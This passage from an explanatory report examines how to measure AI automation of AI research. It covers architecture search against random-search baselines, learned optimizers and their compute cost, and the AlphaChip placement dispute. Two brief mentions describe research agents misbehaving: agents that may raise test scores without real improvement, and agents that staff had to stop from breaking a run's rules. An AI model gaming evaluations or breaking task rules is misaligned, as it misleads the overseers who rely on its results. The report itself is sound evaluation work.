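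If the agent had no influence and each option was equally likely to be drawn, the analysts' choices would match the agent's about 50% of the time. An 86% match would be expected if analysts followed the agent in 72% of decisions and chose independently in the other 28%, agreeing with it by chance in half of those (72 + 14 = 86). Yet about half of the respondents to a later survey rated the final recommendation as more their own ideas than the AI's (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

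An analyst who felt in charge would probably rate such a task AL3, even though the agent had settled most of the open questions. Staff ratings may therefore be too low where Claude's are too high. The problem may be smaller in AI research than in the experiment, because the analysts lost nothing by following the agent when both options were reasonable, and researchers are likely to have stronger views about their own projects. But averaging staff ratings with Claude's wouldn't fix the problem. It would be better to check the records for a random sample of tasks to see who first proposed each important choice and whether a person ever rejected the agent's proposal.

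### Research that does not look like human research

Epoch AI warned that a list of human tasks could miss most of the work if AI does research differently from people. An agent might run thousands of slightly different training experiments and keep whatever works, without forming a hypothesis or writing up the results. Someone rating "form a hypothesis" would find AI doing very little of it and could conclude that people were still doing the work.

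Because Anthropic's index draws its sample from records, it can include work that agents do in an unfamiliar way, as long as that work leaves a trace. A list based on job descriptions would leave it out. But the sample is from July 2026, so newer kinds of work will appear only if Anthropic samples again.

Records also include work that was done only because AI made it easy, such as the 800 software fixes at Anthropic. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does. If a sample contained many fixes like Anthropic's and every record counted equally, the AI-led share would rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Grouping partly protects against this, because hundreds of similar fixes may end up in a single node, which adds only one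 task to the list if nodes count equally.

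## Comparing with a simple baseline: AutoML and neural architecture search

An automation level records who did a task, but not whether the automated choices were good. An agent that runs thousands of slightly different training experiments and keeps the best result would get a high rating, even if choosing the experiments at random would have worked just as well. Researchers met this problem years before language models could run experiments, in automated machine learning, or AutoML. AutoML software chooses the type of model and its settings for a given set of data. Neural architecture search is the branch of AutoML that chooses how many layers of calculation a neural network has, what each layer does and how the layers connect.

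These systems have three parts. The search space is the set of designs the software can consider, which people usually define in advance. The search strategy determines which design to try next. The scoring method estimates how good each design is, typically by training it and testing it on data not used in training. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) lists many strategies, including some that imitate evolution and some that learn by trial and error. The simplest is random search, which tries designs at random and keeps the best. Random search doesn't use earlier results to choose the next design, so the difference between its result and another strategy's result shows what the other strategy adds.

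### Zoph and Le's search

Two researchers at Google made the field popular. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For image recognition the procedure had four steps:

1. For each layer, the controller outputs the height, width and number of its filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. The height and width can each be 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the number can be 24, 36, 48 or 64. The controller also outputs which earlier layers feed into this one.
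2. A program builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures and turns it into a reward.
4. The controller's own numbers change so that choices behind a good network become more likely next time.

The rule for the last step is:

change in the controller ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P

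R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and P is the probability that the controller gave this design. The term ∇ log P is the direction of change that raises this probability. A design therefore becomes more likely if it beats the average and less likely if it falls short.

Each layer has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible filter settings, so a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ possible designs before counting the connections. The controller tried 12,800 of them, training 800 networks at once on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. According to the survey, the search took three to four weeks, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days. Zoph and Le then tuned the training settings of the best design and trained it fully.

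| Design | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Controller sets filters and connections | 5.50% |
| Controller also sets how far filters move at each step | 6.01% |
| Two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at fixed positions | 4.47% |
| The same design with 40 more filters in every layer | 3.65% |
| Human-designed DenseNet of a similar type | 3.74% |
| Best human-designed DenseNet in the comparison | 3.46% |

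The headline result was an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the similar human design. But Zoph and Le, rather than the controller, added the 40 extra filters, which lowered the error by 0.82 points, nine times that margin. They also chose where to put the pooling layers.

In a second experiment, the controller designed a small component for a language model. Zoph and Le scored it by perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. The model with the new component reached 62.4 on a standard collection of text, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. This time they ran random search as a control, and the controller found better designs. The component also slightly improved Google's translation system without retuning, which is some evidence that its benefits were not limited to one dataset.

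Google presented this work to the public as a way to automate expertise. In May 2017 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced it under the name AutoML. He hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design neural networks, which only a few people with doctorates could do at the time. In November the New York Times ran the headline "Building A.I. That Can Build A.I.", and in January 2018 Google announced Cloud AutoML, a commercial service. The headline fairly describes the loop between the controller and the networks it designs, but omits the people who listed the filters the controller could choose from, placed the pooling layers and widened the final network.

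### Cutting the cost by sharing weights

Few laboratories could run a search that took 17,000 GPU-days. One way to reduce the compute was to search for a small block of layers, called a cell, instead of a whole network. As *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains, researchers could search for a good cell on CIFAR-10 and then stack copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. This made the search smaller, but people now decided how to stack the cells.

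Weight sharing saved far more. Zoph and Le's program trained a network's weights, its adjustable numbers, from scratch for every design. ENAS instead keeps one large set of weights that covers every design in the search space. Each new design inherits its weights from this set, so the program can score it almost at once. DARTS, a later method, starts with a weighted mixture of all the allowed operations at each connection. Training adjusts the mixture, and DARTS then keeps the operation with the largest weight in it.

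Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, estimated that scoring one CIFAR-10 design took four GPU-hours with full training but about 0.8 minutes with shared weights. Weight sharing cut a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. But a design might do well with shared weights and badly when trained on its own, in which case the search would pick the wrong one.

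### Testing the searches against random choice

By 2019 there were dozens of search methods, and most of their published results beat random search. Li and Talwalkar noticed that little effort had gone into the random search baselines. On CIFAR-10, the ENAS paper tested only one random design and the DARTS paper tested 24.

Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS used and added early stopping, a standard technique. Their program briefly trained more than 700 random designs, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this until few were left. They also tested random search with shared weights.

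| Method on CIFAR-10 | GPU-days | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as Li and Talwalkar reran it | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search from the DARTS researchers | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

DARTS still came first, but its lead shrank from about half a point to 0.07. In five further runs, random search with shared weights did slightly worse, and the average over all six was 2.92%. On the language task it beat DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.9, but did worse than DARTS, at 56.5, when Li and Talwalkar repeated the search with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices). This one-point difference between runs of the same method is larger than many of the improvements researchers were publishing. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from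 three leading conferences, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues used an even simpler random baseline. They ran each method ten times with different seeds and compared its chosen designs with ten random ones, each drawn once and trained in the same way. On the language task the random designs had an average perplexity of 60.13, against 59.88 for ENAS, 60.61 for DARTS and 61.99 for a third method, NAO. On CIFAR-10 all three methods beat the random designs, but by less than half a percentage point.

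Weight sharing was part of the problem. Yu and colleagues took a search space small enough to train all 32 designs separately, ten times each, and compared the true ranking with the ranking under shared weights. The rank correlation was −0.004, where 1 means the two orders match and 0 means they are unrelated. For image networks it was 0.195. The searches had been learning from scores that barely reflected how good the designs were. When Yu and colleagues trained the image networks separately, the search beat random choice by a clear margin, so the strategies could work when given accurate scores.

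The broadest check covered eight methods and five sets of images. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used each method to find eight designs, drew eight random designs from the same search space, and trained all of them with that method's own training procedure. They then calculated the relative improvement:

RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) ÷ accuracy of random designs

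The searched and random designs share a search space and a training procedure, so these can't explain the difference between the two groups. The eight methods and five datasets give 40 values of RI. Thirteen are negative, which means the search did worse than the random designs, and the largest is 2.87%. Only one method, PDARTS, beat the random designs on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, which researchers had used to develop most of these methods, the values range from −0.48% to 0.74%.

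Both Yu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compared searches with the average random design, which is easier to beat than the best of many. When Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space, the average accuracy was 97.03% and the best was 97.56%, so keeping the best design would have gained half a percentage point. But fully training that many networks would take roughly 300 GPU-days, judging by Li and Talwalkar's runs, while each search in the comparison took less than four. A fair random search therefore needs the same compute budget as the method it is compared with.

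### Where the gains came from

The worst of the 214 random designs was 96.18% accurate. The people who defined the search space had already excluded nearly all the bad networks, so any search method would find a good one, as would picking at random. Yang and colleagues tried to make the space worse by replacing its carefully chosen operations with cruder ones, but the accuracies shifted by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure of the cell mattered more than the operations the search selected.

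How people trained the networks mattered even more. Yang and colleagues took eight random designs and trained them in ten ways, from a plain procedure to one with every popular trick, such as blanking out patches of the pictures and training for longer. The fullest procedure beat the plainest by over 3 points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full procedure, one of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

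The language task followed the same pattern. Zoph and Le's automatically designed component reached a perplexity of 62.4. By 2019, according to Li and Talwalkar's comparison, better training methods had brought a model using the LSTM, which people designed in 1997, to 57.3. Another human-designed variant reached 54.4, better than every automatic design they listed.

These searches can still be useful to a company that needs an accurate network, whether the accuracy comes from the search strategy or the search space. But the distinction matters for measuring automation, because a search space that experts spent years refining is human work, which the statement "AI designed the network" leaves out.

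### Automation that lasted

Some automatically found designs did come into wide use. The best known is EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition models that Google researchers published in 2019. It was a success for architecture search, but people did part of the design work. An automated search produced the smallest model from building blocks that people had designed. The researchers then devised a rule for enlarging it, which sets how much to increase the network's depth, its width and the size of the input images.

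Hyperparameter tuning became more routine. Its task is narrower than architecture search, since people list the settings and their ranges and the software only finds good values. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, automatic tuning improved the LSTM model's perplexity from 57.3 to 56.3 using 13 GPU-days of compute. Free software packages now include several such methods. They save the hours that people used to spend adjusting settings by hand, whether or not anyone considers this doing science.

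### Searches led by language models

Language models can write the code for a new network instead of choosing from a fixed set of options, which seems to remove the human-designed search space. In the boldest claim of this kind, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) called its system, ASI-Arch, the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". The title refers to AlphaGo, the program that surprised human experts at Go.

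ASI-Arch searched for better versions of linear attention. Language models use attention to relate each word to the others, and the linear kind needs less computation on long texts. One agent proposed a change and wrote the code, another trained and tested the new design, and a third analysed the results for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments on small models and retested about 400 designs on larger ones, using 20,000 GPU-hours in total. Liu and colleagues counted 106 of these designs as state of the art.

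The gains were small. After a longer training run, the best of five finalists averaged 48.51 on a set of benchmarks, against 47.84 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Some of the advantage also shrank as the models grew. One finalist, ContentSharpRouter, had a training loss 0.26 lower than a human-designed baseline at 20 million parameters, but only 0.05 lower at 340 million. Critics online objected to the paper's boastful claims and suspected that the best scores were luck, which is a reasonable worry when someone picks five winners from hundreds of candidates.

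A random baseline is especially important here because 1,350 of the 1,773 small designs, or 76%, beat the model that the search started from, which may have been easy to improve. Liu and colleagues also announced a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of record designs rose in a straight line with compute. Random search would also produce a straight line if a fixed fraction of its designs passed the test. People also supplied the starting design, the benchmarks, the scoring formula and a library of ideas from nearly 100 research papers.

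A similar approach, "code evolution", has since been tested more strictly. A language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the system builds on the promising ones, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code evolution system, with much simpler uses of a language model on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. One simple method, which asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best one, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Another, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, did so on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

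People's choices again made the larger difference. On one problem, where a lower number is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the one from search alone.

AI can now do part of that work. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model builds the search space, and ordinary algorithms then search it. Evolution and random search performed about equally well, each winning three of six tasks. But on one image task, random search had an error of 11.28% after 160 tries in this space, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 tries in einspace, an earlier space that people designed. Using the same search strategy in different spaces is a way to measure the language model's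 contribution, which was large on this task. We can therefore no longer assume that the search space is human work.

Scoring remains a weak point. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), which also uses agents to improve linear attention, warns that the agents may raise their test scores without improving broader capabilities. Adoption in a leading commercial model would be better evidence, since a company would be risking an expensive training run on the design. But companies seldom publish their models' designs, so outsiders usually can't tell where the designs came from.

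### Crediting only the gain over random search

These results suggest a rule for any claim that an automated system improved a model:

credited gain = result of the automated search − result of random search in the same space with the same budget

For errors and other scores where lower is better, the sign is reversed. The figure should come with a list of what people supplied. Li and Talwalkar proposed expressing the gain in compute instead, as the "multiple of random search", which is how many times as much compute random search would need to do equally well. Both versions measure the quality of the automated choices, not the labour saved. Random search is also automation, and if it saves someone a week of adjusting settings, a count of hours saved should include that week even though the credited gain is zero.

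*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods using autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that help. The researchers gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and ran it three times. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

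| Method | What it may change | Score | Gain over start | Gain over random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0037 | 0 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0006 | −0.0031 |
| CMA-ES, a classical tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0125 | 0.0088 |
| TPE, another classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0142 | 0.0105 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0171 | 0.0134 |
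| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 | 0.0140 | No matching baseline |

The Qwen agent improved on the starting settings, so a report could truthfully say that AI had tuned the model without human help. Random search did better, though, which makes the agent's credited gain negative. The agent settled early on a narrow range of settings and hardly explored the rest.

The best result came from CMA-ES and Claude together, with a total gain of 0.0171. Random search would have achieved 0.0037 of that, which leaves a credited gain of 0.0134. CMA-ES alone, which engineers were using long before language models, accounts for 0.0088 of the credited gain. The remaining 0.0046, about 27% of the total, is Claude's. That share is uncertain because each method had only three runs, and the best run of CMA-ES alone scored 0.9741, almost as good as the combined method's average.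 The budget also excludes the compute that the language models used, so the comparison somewhat favours them.

People supplied the original program, the data, the score, the five-minute limit on each trial and the range of each setting. They also told the language models what hardware they were using and warned them about running out of memory, which ruined 56% of the random trials. Software picked out the 14 settings automatically, but it did so by searching for names that Karpathy had written in capital letters.

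The agent that edits code is harder to judge because it could change far more than the 14 settings, so the random search in the table is not a fair baseline. Random edits to the code would not be a useful baseline either, because they would nearly always break the program. A closer equivalent is the simple method that Gideoni and colleagues used: ask the same model for many independent edits without showing it earlier results, test them with the same GPU time, and keep the best. The agent's lead over that method would measure how much it gains from learning from its own experiments.

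## Counting the full cost and testing on new problems: learned optimizers

Giving an automated method and its baseline the same budget makes it fair to compare their results, but it leaves out the resources used to build the automated method. For some tools, these are most of the total. Learned optimizers can take an enormous amount of compute to build, and their builders hope to save at least that much over thousands of later uses. They automate two jobs in AI research: designing the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, and tuning that rule for each new problem. Whether they save anything overall depends largely on how they perform on problems unlike the ones their builders used.

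### What an optimizer does

An optimizer is the part of a training program that changes the weights. At each step the program calculates the loss, which measures how far the model's output falls short, and the gradient, which gives how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

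If the step size is too large, training becomes unstable, and if it is too small, training wastes compute. Adam, a method from 2014, adjusts the steps for each weight by keeping two running averages:

new weight = old weight − step size × (average gradient ÷ √average squared gradient)

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 4 at every step and another has a gradient of 0.04. The fraction in brackets is 1 for both weights, so they move equally fast. If a weight's gradient alternates between 4 and −4, the average is close to zero and the weight barely moves. Adam became the default for many language-model training pipelines, according to *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026). People still have to choose its overall step size and how that changes during training.

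### Training the optimizer itself

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the update formula with a small neural network that takes in a weight's gradient and outputs the change to make to that weight. The same network handles every weight but keeps a separate memory for each.

Training this optimizer network takes two loops. In the inner loop, the network trains a small model for 100 steps. In the outer loop, called meta-training, a program adds up the small model's losses over those steps and adjusts the network so that the total will be lower next time. The outer loop also needs an optimizer, and the researchers used Adam.

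On a small model that reads handwritten digits, the learned optimizer beat Adam and three other standard methods, all with tuned step sizes. It still beat them when the model had twice as many units or a second layer, or when training lasted 200 steps. But it failed when the researchers changed the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, from one common choice to another.

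### VeLO

A natural remedy was to meta-train on far more kinds of problem. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) did this at Google on an unprecedented scale. Its optimizer uses two levels of network. For each block of weights in the model, a larger network takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It then sets the parameters of a tiny network, with only four units per layer, that updates each weight in the block. Most of the calculation happens once per block instead of once per weight, so each step takes little compute.

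The meta-training tasks included image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimizers. The program made small random changes to VeLO, trained models to the end with each version, and moved VeLO towards the changes that gave lower final losses. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts that at roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

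Metz and colleagues said that VeLO needed no tuning. They tested it on 83 small problems that each took less than an hour on one chip. VeLO beat Adam with a tuned step size on all of them, and on about half, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. In a single run, VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the problems. These problems resembled the meta-training tasks, so they were a weak test of how well VeLO would do on different kinds of problems.

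Metz and colleagues also reported where VeLO failed. It fell behind tuned methods on models above about 500 million parameters and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. It got worse as training approached and passed 200,000 steps. It also did poorly when used to continue an earlier training run, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Even on a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs failed until the researchers added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights but brings back a setting that somebody has to tune.

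### An independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four larger problems from a public benchmark. They left the competing optimizers on default settings, which should have favoured VeLO. Each optimizer had limited time to reach a target on the training data and another on validation data, which the model had not trained on. A score of 1 means an optimizer was the fastest on every problem.

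| Optimizer | Training targets reached | Training score | Validation targets reached | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |

Adam easily beat VeLO at reducing the training loss, which is what VeLO had learned to do. Rezk and colleagues put the gap down to VeLO's weak performance on unfamiliar problems, and perhaps to a better default schedule for Adam's step size. Some of VeLO's steps are also slow. In a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, each took 1.48 seconds, against 1.07 for NAdamW. But Adam still won when they counted steps instead of time, with VeLO's training score falling to 0 and Adam's staying at 1.00.

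Users mostly care about performance on new data, and VeLO's validation results are better than the paper's sceptical conclusion suggests. But Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO gained by fitting the training data less closely, which can help when a model is close to memorising it. VeLO's lead was also over untuned optimizers. On ImageNet, it reached 72.9% validation accuracy and NAdamW reached 71.4%, while tuned settings reached 77.5%.

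The claim that VeLO needs no tuning held up worst. A user has to tell VeLO in advance how many steps training will last. When Rezk and colleagues gave it the true number, it missed the training target on the advertising problem but reached the one on a chemistry problem. When they gave it 75% of that number, it reached the advertising target but missed the chemistry one. A user would therefore have to tune this setting by trying several values.

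### AlgoPerf

Much of the disagreement about optimizers comes from how much tuning each one receives. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a "cycle of hype and abandonment" for new methods and proposes ending it with a competition called AlgoPerf, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs. The eight problems listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* range from translation to reconstructing medical scans. Entrants may change the training algorithm but not the model or the data, and everyone's code runs on the same machine with eight GPUs. Entries are scored on the time they take to reach a validation target.

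Entrants can compete in two ways. In one, the organisers try five settings per problem and count the fastest. In the other, the method must tune itself, and any time it spends on tuning counts as training time. Either way, entrants can't choose different settings for each problem by hand. The organisers also tested slightly altered problems, chosen after entries had closed, and a method that failed on one lost its result on the original problem.

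The first round drew 18 entries, none of which reached the target on every problem. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that the winner with outside tuning was Distributed Shampoo, which trained models about 28% faster on average than a NAdamW baseline. Among the self-tuning methods, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat its baseline, by about 8%. It was also about 10% faster than the baseline with outside tuning on the seven problems that both could solve. People designed both winners, and Schedule-Free AdamW, which needed no meta-training, came closer to tuning-free training than most attempts to automate it.

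Scoring the entries fairly took about 49,000 hours on the eight-GPU machine, or nearly 400,000 GPU-hours. But the rules count only the compute needed to use a method, so the 4,000 TPU-months spent training VeLO would not have affected its score.

### Lion and Muon

Automated search can also produce an ordinary formula instead of a network. Google researchers found the optimizer Lion, published in 2023, by evolving short programs. Their software started from AdamW (Adam with weight decay), made random changes, tested the results on small training tasks and kept the promising ones. People then simplified the winning program. Lion keeps one running average per weight instead of Adam's two, which saves memory. It uses only the sign of that average, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount.

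Keller Jordan and colleagues designed Muon by hand in 2024. Most of a network's weights are arranged in matrices, and Muon updates each matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients and then orthogonalizes the result, which evens it out so that a few directions don't dominate.

Researchers have often claimed that new optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Some of that speed-up can come from comparing a carefully tuned new optimizer with AdamW using a step size copied from an older project. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2026) tuned each optimizer separately. The fastest ones, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices, which Lion does not. But their speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4 times on models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse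 late in training, so a lead halfway through is weak evidence of which will finish ahead.

AI agents can now do the same kind of search with more knowledge of earlier work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs, they had cut the human record of 2,990 steps to 2,930. Their best methods combined and tuned variants of Muon that people had recently published. When the agents had to propose new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it breaking the rules. The agents did useful research, but this result does not show that they could have invented Muon.

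### Cheaper learned optimizers

Learned optimizers now take far less compute to meta-train. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with tiny images, then used it to train language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It stayed stable and did better than both VeLO and a tuned AdamW.

Much of this success comes from having people do some of the work again. The user tunes Celo2's step size, as with Adam, and Celo2 borrows orthogonalization from the hand-designed optimizer Muon. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in orthogonalizing a learned update instead of an average of gradients, so comparing the two isolates what the learning adds. On a model with 124 million parameters, this version had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, but this is weak evidence because rankings often change late in training.

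Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved Celo2 by training it first to imitate Muon and then to outperform it. Meta-training took less than 7 GPU-hours. The new version beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) presents an optimizer that stayed effective for 100,000 steps after meta-training on runs of only 160 steps. Its main comparison is with Adam and gradient descent, not Muon.

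### The break-even sum

Whether a tool was worth building depends on a simple sum:

uses needed to break even = cost of building ÷ saving per use

Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours. Suppose a researcher with a small problem would otherwise try 15 step sizes for Adam, at one TPU-hour each, and VeLO does equally well in a single run of one TPU-hour. Each use then saves 14 TPU-hours, so VeLO saves as much compute as its training used after about 209,000 projects. The whole field could conceivably run that many, but one laboratory could not.

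Now suppose a company trains larger models, at 100 TPU-months each with Adam, and already knows good settings. If VeLO cut the cost by 10%, each use would save 10 TPU-months and 400 uses would be enough. But this assumes that it always works. When it fails, the company has wasted 90 TPU-months and still has to train the model with Adam:

| Share of runs that fail | Average saving per run | Runs needed to break even |
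|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 TPU-months | 400 |
| 5% | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 | 800 |
| 10% | 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 90 = 0 | Never |

Spotting a failure early reduces the loss, but a tool that offers a small saving must still be very reliable on new problems to save anything overall.

The compute used to build Celo2 hardly matters, at least if one leaves out the experiments that led to the final recipe, but the overhead of each use matters more. Moudgil and colleagues report that orthogonalization makes training take about 1.3 times as long as with Adam for the same number of steps, so Celo2 needs about 23% fewer steps to finish at the same time. It also needs more memory.

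The same calculation applies to research by agents. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours to reduce the number of training steps by 2%. If the saving carried over to other models and each step took no longer, it would take 700,000 GPU-hours of training to save as much compute as the search used. A single very large training run can exceed that, but the agents only tested their methods on a small model.

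Anyone deciding whether to use VeLO today can ignore the 4,000 TPU-months it took to train, because Google has already done the training and released the optimizer. But a company should count that compute when it decides whether to build such a tool, or when it claims that automation has saved research effort.

### Separate entries for new problems and adoption

An average over many tests can hide the failures that matter most. The optimizer from Huang and colleagues beat Muon at two of three model sizes but lost at the size closest to commercial use. Anyone reporting on an automated tool should therefore include a separate entry for problems unlike those used to build the tool, and explain how they differ: larger models, longer training or another kind of data.

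Adoption should also be recorded separately. Muon has strong adoption: according to NVIDIA, developers used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the best open models. Learned optimizers have no comparable adoption. Moudgil and colleagues describe their practical adoption as limited, and in July 2026 Huang and colleagues still called hand-designed optimizers the dominant choice. A tool that nobody uses has saved no research time, however well it does in tests. Low adoption doesn't prove that a tool is bad, though, since teams may prefer a method they know.

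## Reproducing the result: AI-designed chip layouts and GPU code

Learned optimizers have few users, but Google has used its chip-layout system, AlphaChip, in three generations of its TPUs. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether AlphaChip beats older methods. The dispute has lasted partly because Google ran its main tests on confidential chip designs, so nobody outside the company can repeat those tests.

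### Arranging the blocks on a chip

A chip contains millions of logic gates, which are tiny circuits, and larger ready-made blocks called macros, many of which hold memory. Floorplanning, or macro placement, means deciding where the macros go. Long wires delay signals and use more power. Too many wires in one area cause congestion, which forces some of them to take a longer route. Moving a macro to shorten one wire often lengthens another. There are also too many possible layouts to try them all. If each macro took up one cell of a 30-by-30 grid, 100 macros could be arranged in about 10²⁹³ ways.

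Engineers divide a chip into dozens of sections and lay out each one with commercial software. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020) reports that experts still spent weeks improving each section, partly because the software could take hours to evaluate a single layout.

### How AlphaChip works

Mirhoseini, Goldie and their colleagues worked at Google, and their method appeared in *Nature* in June 2021. It has four steps:

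1. Software groups the gates into a few thousand clusters and divides the chip's surface into a grid.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first. It cannot choose a cell that is already too full.
3. A simpler program places the clusters of gates, treating wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
4. The program estimates the quality of the finished layout, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that good layouts become more likely.

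The estimate in the last step is called the proxy cost, and lower is better. The 2020 version combined wire length and congestion and set a fixed limit on density, meaning how tightly parts are packed. In later tests of Google's public code, the formula was:

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wire length here is also an estimate. For each wire, the program finds the smallest rectangle around the parts that wire connects and adds together the rectangle's width and height. Training needs hundreds of thousands of layouts, so evaluating each one with commercial software would be impractical.

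AlphaChip can also learn from earlier designs by pre-training on other chip sections before it starts on a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it on 20 TPU sections, then trained it further on each of five new ones. They reported that it produced "superhuman or comparable" layouts in under six hours, while the human design team had taken several weeks.

They also compared it with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck, though less often as it runs. In Google's tests, annealing took 18 hours and produced layouts with 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion on average.

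### The critics and Nature's review

The first challenge came from another team at Google, whose 2022 paper *Stronger Baselines* claimed that a properly implemented version of annealing beat the new method. Google did not publish it. The next year, researchers at the University of California San Diego tested Google's public code and reached a similar conclusion (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*).

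In *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov combined the two studies and argued that Google's method was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. The magazine *Communications of the ACM* published a version of his critique in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Markov ran no new experiments, so his conclusion is not a third independent result.

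Three of the method's creators, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), replied the same month in *That Chip Has Sailed*, rejecting both studies and denying Markov's suggestions of misconduct. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Goldie and Mirhoseini were also at Stanford University. They pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and said he had helped write *Stronger Baselines* without disclosing it. They added that a Google committee had found that the data in that paper did not support its conclusions. Cheng and Kahng had helped develop a rival method, RePlAce.

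According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and began a second peer review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum. They quote a *Nature* editor as saying "there is little that actually needs correcting". The outcome supports the paper's account of Google's own experiments, but it does not settle whether a better version of annealing would outperform Google's method on other chips.

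### Testing the objections

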